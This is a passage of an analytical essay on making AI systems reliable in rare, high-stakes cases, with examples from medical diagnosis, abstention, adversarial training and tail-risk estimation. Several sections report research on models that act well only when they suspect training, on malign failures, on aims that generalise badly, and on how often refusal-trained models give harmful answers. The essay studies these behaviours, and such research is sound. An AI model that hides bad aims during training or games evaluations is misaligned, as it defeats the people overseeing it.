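Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, identifies a more basic difficulty. Höltgen treats calibration as a property of a finite set of predictions, which are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that actually occur:

p₁ + … + pₙ = y₁ + … + yₙ,

where each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Höltgen proves that if this holds within each set of events that matter equally to the decision-maker, the policy with the highest expected utility will really produce the highest total utility. Calibration over a mixture of trivial and grave decisions gives no such assurance. A system could overstate the risk in 100 minor decisions and understate it in three grave ones, and the totals could still match.

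If high-stakes decisions are assessed separately, there are usually too few of them to check the system's predictions. Suppose a patient has three major operations in a lifetime, each with a predicted 10 per cent risk of a serious complication. The predicted total is 0.3 complications, which can't match the actual total because that must be a whole number. A short run of successes is also weak evidence, since a system with a 30 per cent chance of error on each decision will get five in a row right 17 per cent of the time.

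A hospital can pool decisions across many patients, and Höltgen shows that it is enough for the pooled events to be of approximately equal importance. That answers the objection for common operations, but for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, the hospital has to assume that the pooled patients are similar enough to this one for their record to apply.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

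A hospital can add a separate detector that measures how far a new case lies from the training data and refers cases beyond a set distance, rather than relying on the model's stated confidence. Suppose one case in 1,000 is novel, and the system errs on 30 per cent of novel cases and 3 per cent of familiar ones. Suppose also that the detector flags 80 per cent of the novel cases and 5 per cent of the familiar ones.

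Out of 1,000 cases, the detector will flag about 51, and on average fewer than one of these will be novel. The system would get only 3.4 per cent of flagged cases wrong, so if an error costs 100 and deferring a case costs 5, the hospital would do better to ignore the detector. Deferring flagged cases becomes better if an error on a novel case costs 1,000, because answering a flagged case then costs 7.7 on average. It is also better if the detector flags only 0.5 per cent of familiar cases, because the system would then get 6.7 per cent of flagged cases wrong. A detector for rare dangers therefore needs a very low rate of false flags, unless the dangers are extreme.

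Looking unfamiliar is also different from being hard to classify. Metal hardware in a limb looks odd, but the model in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues recognised it easily. The untreated pneumothorax patients whom another model missed may have looked ordinary to a detector of unfamiliar cases.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often, on average, the set will contain the right answer. Suppose a hospital holds back 99 labelled cases from training. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right diagnosis. For a 90 per cent guarantee, it takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15 per cent.

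If the system gave a patient a 60 per cent probability of pneumonia, 30 per cent of heart failure and 5 per cent of a blood clot in the lung, its set of diagnoses would contain the first two. The hospital could let the system decide when the set contains exactly one diagnosis and refer the patient otherwise.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model will produce large sets.

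However, the hit rate is an average over all patients. If 1 per cent of patients have a rare disease, the sets could miss it every time and still reach 90 per cent overall by being right for 90.9 per cent of the other patients.

A hospital can get a separate guarantee for the rare disease by setting its cut-off using only held-back cases of that disease. With n such cases, it can guarantee a hit rate of at most n/(n + 1), unless it includes the disease in every patient's set. The seven images of pneumomediastinum in the chest X-ray archive would support a guarantee of 87.5 per cent, and only if none of them were used for training. A guarantee of 95 per cent needs at least 19 cases, and one of 99.9 per cent needs 999.

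No method can extend the guarantee to every individual without further assumptions. If a patient's exact combination of symptoms, age and history has never occurred before, the records are consistent with such patients having pneumonia, but also with them having a blood clot. To be reliable in both cases, the set has to contain both diagnoses, and the same reasoning applies to every other disease. The set would then nearly always contain every disease, which is no help to a doctor. Saying anything useful about this patient requires assuming that they resemble other patients in some respect, and the data alone cannot confirm that for someone so unusual.

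### Facts that appear once, and tests that reward guessing

Language models can answer "I don't know", but they often give a false answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked one model for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper attributes such errors partly to rare facts and partly to how developers score their models.

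A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should be wrong on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts. Their argument uses Alan Turing's estimate that if a fifth of the entries in a sample are the only one of their kind, about a fifth of new entries will be of kinds missing from the sample. If the model gives a date for one of these new entries anyway, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

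Their theorem puts a lower limit on the error rate. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 20 per cent, E at 364, N at 100 million and δ at zero, the limit is 18 per cent. With N at one million, it is about 8 per cent.

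The result applies to facts without a pattern. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argues that there is no such statistical reason for models to invent publication titles, because few titles appear only once in the training data. Much of medicine follows patterns, but a side effect of a rarely used drug might appear in only one case report.

Even with this limit, false answers are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so δ would be large. Abstention therefore has to come from later training, but common tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

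They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t). If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction. With a loss of 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for abstaining, t is 0.95 and the exam deducts 19 points for a wrong answer. *Nature* published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026. How much the change would help depends on how closely developers train their models towards these benchmarks.

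### An exam that penalises confident errors

Radiology already has a test of roughly this kind. Datta and colleagues used the first version to compare radiologists with chatbots. The second version has 200 cases, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes how 16 models and a panel of radiologists did on it. Test-takers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, and they can answer "I don't know". A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

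The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the radiologists on raw accuracy and almost matched them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising which cases to hand over. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The exam's developers say that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more.

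The scoring rule is still lenient for a hospital. A confident error loses no more points than a confident right answer gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Suppose one system answers all 200 cases with full confidence and is right on 140, while another answers 100, is right on 90 and abstains on the rest. Each scores 800 points. If the penalties were instead 100 per error and 5 per referral, they would total 6,000 for the first system and 1,500 for the second. A stricter penalty could therefore produce a quite different ranking.

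These results count against the fourth premise as a general claim. Some models are much better than others at recognising the cases they handle poorly, so the ability exists and developers can presumably improve it. But the exam tests difficult cases rather than cases unlike anything in the training data. The premise is much more plausible for novel cases and hidden subgroups.

### Choosing who should decide

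Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral, as if the person who receives the case were never wrong. In learning to defer, a developer trains the system to estimate both its own chance of error and the expert's, and to hand over a case only when the expert's is sufficiently lower. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for a referral, the system should defer when its chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than 5 percentage points. It should keep a case if its chance of error is 20 per cent and the doctor's is 25 per cent, but hand the case over if the figures are 12 and 2 per cent.

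Learning when to defer to an expert is hard in rare cases, because the developer needs records of experts' answers to the same kinds of case, and there are few. It also matters which expert receives the case. Physicians in the RaDaR trial were right on only about 12 per cent of rare-disease cases before they had any help, so deferring to a similar physician would achieve little. A specialist in the right disease might do much better, but choosing that specialist already requires a good guess at the diagnosis.

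People can be as overconfident as models. The Israeli news report *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026) describes a study in which professionals were right on about 37 per cent of difficult X-rays but remained very confident. If the person receiving a case has a 63 per cent chance of error, the true expected loss from a referral is about 68, and the system should keep the case unless its own chance of error is higher than 68 per cent.

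### The person who receives the case

Referrals also take staff time, and they are likely to take the most when the system most needs help. Suppose a department handles 2,000 images a day, the system refers a tenth of them, and each takes a doctor five minutes to read. The referrals then take about 17 hours of doctors' time a day. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the detector flags every image as unfamiliar, that rises to 167 hours. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar surge when the traffic signals failed.

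The doctor may also see the system's suggestion, which can mislead if it is well argued. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study, published in August 2026, in which ten readers assessed 100 chest-imaging cases with help from a language model. Better-argued explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but multiplied the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 1.71. A reader who would otherwise accept 40 per cent of incorrect suggestions would then accept about 53 per cent. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a tumour as a synovial sarcoma with a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers agreed.

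Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion. This is more reassuring for a hospital that refers its rare cases to specialists than for one that gives them to whoever is on duty. Hiding the suggestion until the doctor has formed an opinion might reduce the problem, but physicians who used RareLens this way still did worse than the system alone.

Doctors may also lose skill if a system does most of the work. The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they detected precancerous growths at a rate of 22.4 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent previously. The study was observational, so changes in the patients, the workload or the doctors' attention could explain some of the fall. It also concerns a routine examination, and the ability to recognise rare diseases may decline at a different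 rate or not at all. If the loss is real, it affects abstention, because a system that abstains relies on doctors' skill, which everyday use of the system may be eroding.

One precaution is to send doctors a random sample of the cases the system would have decided by itself, without showing them its answers. In the department above, the system decides 1,800 images a day. Referring one in 50 would add 36 readings, or three hours of work. The doctors would keep some practice on ordinary cases, and the hospital would learn how often the system's confident answers are wrong. Over 250 working days, the sample would include about nine images of a type that makes up one in 1,000. If the system's error rate on that type were 30 per cent, the chance of finding two or more errors among the nine would be about 80 per cent. Someone would still have to notice that the nine images were of the same type.

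## When a single error is too many

A hospital that checks a random sample of its system's decisions finds errors only after the system has made them. This is acceptable if the hospital can correct the system before the errors add up to much harm, but not if the first error is a disaster.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), uses this difference to separate two problems. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much. In that setting, people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

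In such a setting, future cases don't have to resemble past ones. The system may handle an unfamiliar kind of case badly at first, but its developers can add those cases to the training data, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the total value of the outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that has the right aims, below a constant times ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision is then at most a constant times ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

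If the constant and ρ are both 1 and k is 100, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. If a single decision could lead to a loss of a million, the limit after 100 million decisions would be 10,000 per decision, which is not reassuring.

Mathematicians have proved limits like this for convex loss functions, a simple class, but not for neural networks. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly in practice. The main remaining task is to find an objective that rewards the right behaviour, the subject of the third premise. He adds that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation can also get worse through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

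Good average performance is not enough in a high-stakes setting, where one failure may be irreparable. A powerful system might fail on a new kind of input, or with a very small probability, and do lasting damage before anyone could retrain it. Its developers need to be able to say that it will never do anything catastrophic, even in the worst case. With a failure rate of one in a million, a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail about once a day.

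The same decision can be high-stakes for one party and low-stakes for another. A missed case of pneumonia may kill the patient, but a health service that makes millions of diagnoses can count it as one error among many and retrain its system. Some researchers reserve "catastrophic" for much larger harms. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example, and describes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic.

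The number of errors needed to cause serious harm limits what developers can currently claim about safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use, but states that the argument works only where an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions. The argument relies on continued training to keep the system's error rate steady during use. Developers cannot rely on continued training in this way when they have no chance to learn from the first serious error.

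### Fixing failures one at a time

If a risk is spread over countless rare cases, people cannot remove most of it by fixing problems as they appear, according to the essay behind the earlier fire insurer example. Suppose the smallest claim is 1 unit, and the probability density of claim size x is proportional to x^(−k). If k is between 1 and 2, every claim is finite but the mean claim is infinite, because the integral of x × x^(−k) from 1 upwards grows without bound.

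With k at 1.5, for example, the share of claims larger than x is 1/√x. Claims up to 10,000 units contribute 99 units to the mean, and claims up to a million units contribute 999. The total grows without limit as larger claims are included. An insurer with a fixed income therefore has an infinite expected loss, even if it profits almost every month.

Now suppose the insurer investigates each large fire and prevents that sort from recurring. After some decades it has eliminated 95 per cent of fires, including the $5 million fires that used to happen about once a year and the $25 million fires that used to happen about once a decade. Its expected loss is still infinite, because the largest fires have different causes. It also gets fewer warnings, since the moderately large fires have stopped.

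One commenter on the essay objected that real losses have a ceiling, because an insurer never pays more than its policies allow. A ceiling makes the mean finite, but the strategy still fails. If claims in the example above are capped at a million units, the mean claim is 1,999 units. Preventing every fire below 400 units would eliminate 95 per cent of fires but reduce the mean by only 19 units, or about 1 per cent.

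The essay accepts that losses are limited, but attributes the usual difficulty to the number of different rare events rather than the size of any one. For example, if a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and any six might interact to cause a failure, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. If the risk were spread evenly over them, fixing a million sets would remove less than 0.1 per cent of it.

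Another reply was that large technology companies build complex software this way, releasing it with bugs and fixing them as users run into them. The author answered that such software is still full of bugs, which is tolerable only because they rarely kill anyone. Where one bug can be ruinous, companies have to be more careful. In August 2012, a faulty software release ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in about 45 minutes.

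The critic who raised the software example also argued that the required reliability varies by field. A product might win 1 per cent of its possible market with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, half at 0.01 per cent and nearly all at 0.001 per cent. Testing and repair may be enough in one field but not in another. Driving was the essay's example of a problem that piecemeal fixes could not solve, so Waymo's large-scale service supports the critic's reply. However, Waymo's recalls show that new kinds of failure keep appearing.

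The same critic suggested that a system that generalises well might handle rare cases that were absent from its training data. People can often do a new task after a short explanation, or at least recognise that they can't do it safely. If a model learns a principle that covers a million rare cases, its developers don't need to fix each one separately. The critic acknowledged, however, that a system's abilities might generalise well while its aims generalise badly, so that it understands an unfamiliar situation perfectly but pursues the wrong outcome.

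The strength of the long-tails argument therefore depends on whether failures share causes. If a few causes account for most of the harm, fixing them one by one will work. Many missed cases of pneumothorax shared one cause, the model's reliance on chest drains, so a single correction could help many patients. The argument is much stronger for rare combinations of illnesses that have nothing in common.

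### Looking for failures on purpose

Developers can also search for failures before users encounter them. In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs that a model handles badly, and developers then train the model on those inputs. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model added one sentence to a story, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury. Letting an injury through counted as a catastrophic failure.

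The classifier was small by current standards, with 304 million parameters. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples meant to make it err, and GPT-3 paraphrased some of these to produce 12,514 more. The contractors then wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would make the classifier less likely to flag the text. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

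The classifier became harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But they still found failures, and the training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set.

Much of the reliability came from the decision threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence it scored above about 0.2 per cent, which meant rejecting roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. A hospital can't discard a quarter of its healthy patients. It can refer them to a doctor, but that has the drawbacks of abstention.

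Christiano illustrates the basic weakness of such searches by assuming that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures. A thousand copies of the system would accumulate a thousand years of use in one year, revealing about ten more. A widely used system will encounter more situations than its developers tried, however long they search.

He hopes for worst-case guarantees mainly against what he calls malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something harmful. A model that misreads a rare disease has made an ordinary mistake, so preventing every malign failure would still leave most of the errors discussed in earlier sections.

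The Alignment Research Center describes two further problems. Attackers may search harder than the developers did, and an intelligent system with bad aims might behave well whenever it suspects it is being trained.

### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has found

Even if a search finds no failures, developers still need to know how likely one is. By the rule of three, random testing would need about three billion tests without a failure to show that a system fails no more than once in a billion cases. The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability from the model's internal workings instead, without finding an input that causes the failure.

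Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to establish by sampling. But this result depends almost entirely on the features being independent. If the same inputs activated all 20, the probability would be one in 100.

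One method in the proposal approximates the spread of values in each layer of the network and calculates the effect on the next layer. The proposal acknowledges that this can miss connections between layers. In one example, a network checks whether two copies of the same calculation agree. They always do, but the method puts the probability of agreement at 50 per cent. In the reported results, the proposal's methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, an older technique.

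Importance sampling draws examples from a source in which the rare event is more common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability one in 10,000, and an altered version does so with probability one in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. If each counts as a thousandth of an answer, the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers.

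*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal values. Both did better than ordinary sampling on small language models, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied even rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest of these, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so it estimated the probability as zero.

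Their alternative breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be reached through nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. The method starts with many sets of internal values, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. As with a decision threshold, the better choice of method depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

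### Rare behaviour in working language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full-sized language models. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when each model gave only its most likely answer, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer across 10,000 random attempts.

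| Model | Single answer | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have missed most of this risk. However, these figures depend on an automated judge, and an error rate too small to matter in an ordinary test can distort a test for rare events. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests with only harmless answers would appear to have produced a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was below that, at least for Olmo's answers.

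Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by altering each model's internal numerical values to make harmful answers more likely, then correcting for the change. Their method gave similar estimates to ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

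A developer also has to predict how a model will respond to requests that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose with the number of requests, and its negative logarithm tended to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase.

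Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces the behaviour once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the probability is about 0.2 per cent (10⁻²·⁶⁷) for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1.7 per cent (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) for the riskiest of 100,000.

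One study used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability, among 90,000 requests, that Claude models would reveal how to make dangerous substances. Of these forecasts, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help in deciding whether a risk needs attention, but it may not distinguish a 1 per cent chance of disaster from a 10 per cent chance.

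These forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and the researchers did not study what happens otherwise. The method also works best when the worst cases are more extreme versions of cases already tested. A failure with a completely different cause, like the fires the insurer had never seen, might not show up in the test results. All these methods also need a way to recognise the failure. A program can check whether an answer names a dangerous chemical far more easily than it can tell whether a diagnosis of a rare disease is wrong.

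### Limiting what the system can decide

An institution that can't rule out failures can still limit their harm. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that handing over particular kinds of problem can be rational even if a system's aims differ moderately from the client's, provided the system knows more or can do more. Handing over every decision requires their aims to match almost perfectly.

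In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out which decisions to hand over to an AI system and with what limits. In their model, a treatment is worth 1 if it helps a patient and −1 if it fails, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows each group's base rate p, the share of patients whom the treatment would help. The AI system has more information about individual patients than the designer does, but the designer doesn't know whether it will try to help or to do as much harm as possible.

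The designer has two controls: fixing the share of each group that the system may treat, and restricting the information the system receives. People can verify the share without understanding the system's reasons. The designer then compares the best and worst possible results, weighting them according to how cautious the designer wants to be.

Suppose first that the system receives unrestricted information and must treat a share p of the group. At best, it treats exactly the patients who benefit, and at worst it treats as many as possible of those who don't. The table compares these results with the best the designer could do alone, which is to treat everyone if p is above 0.5 and nobody otherwise.

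| Base rate | Designer alone | Best result with AI | Worst result with AI | Possible gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

With a base rate of 0.95, the system can add little, because the designer would already treat nearly everyone correctly. Limiting the treatment rate also limits the harm. Without that limit, a system used at a base rate of 0.05 could treat the 95 per cent of patients who don't benefit and cause a loss of 0.95 instead of 0.05. But even with the limit, the possible gain and the possible loss are equal in every group, so a designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should not use the system at all.

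Restricting the information can improve this ratio of possible gain to possible loss. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, the base rate is 4/9 and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted information and a treatment rate of 4/9, the weighted result is −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody. The designer instead provides only information that can't be used to single out patients whose chance of benefiting is below a third, and lets the system treat a sixth of the group. The best result is 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, so the possible gain is three times the possible loss. The weighted result is 1/36, slightly better than treating nobody.

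The restriction is deliberately one-sided, because the system may still identify patients who are certain to benefit. In groups where the treatment usually helps, the best design instead lets the system identify patients who are certain not to benefit, but limits how well it can identify those who will.

Under this cutoff rule, the designer should rely on the system first in groups whose base rate is closest to the treatment threshold, here 0.5, and extend its use to groups further away if willing to accept more risk. Suppose the base rates are 4/9 for patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 for those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 for those over 75. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop using the system for the oldest group first and the youngest last.

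This is because restricting information protects patients better near the threshold. The guaranteed minimum chance of benefit can't exceed the group's average. The designer can keep the worst average loss per treated patient close to 1/9 in the youngest group, but can't get it below 0.8 in the oldest. The best possible gain per treated patient is 1 in both groups.

A group with a low base rate can still be close to the threshold. If leaving an ill patient untreated is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, which is close to the base rate of a group in which 0.8 per cent are ill. Fudenberg and Liang extend their rule to unequal costs, but they leave out groups with base rates between the threshold and 50 per cent.

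Their model assumes a system with either perfect aims or the worst possible ones, and full knowledge of how patients' characteristics relate to benefit. A prediction-trained system that errs on rare cases meets neither assumption. The result for the worst aims is still a useful limit, because a mistaken system under the same restrictions can't do more harm than one that is trying to. This limit holds without anyone finding a failure or estimating its probability. However, it offers little reassurance where one wrong decision could be irreparable, because it applies to average harm across a group, and the model has no outcome worse than an ineffective treatment.

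The rule also requires the designer to know each group's base rate, which is often unknown for rare groups. If ten of 20 recorded patients benefited from a treatment, the estimated rate is 50 per cent, which would put the group at the top of the list for delegation. But the 95 per cent interval runs from about 27 to 73 per cent, so the group might belong much lower. For a new disease there may be no records, and the designer would have to guess both the base rate and how much the system's information could reveal.
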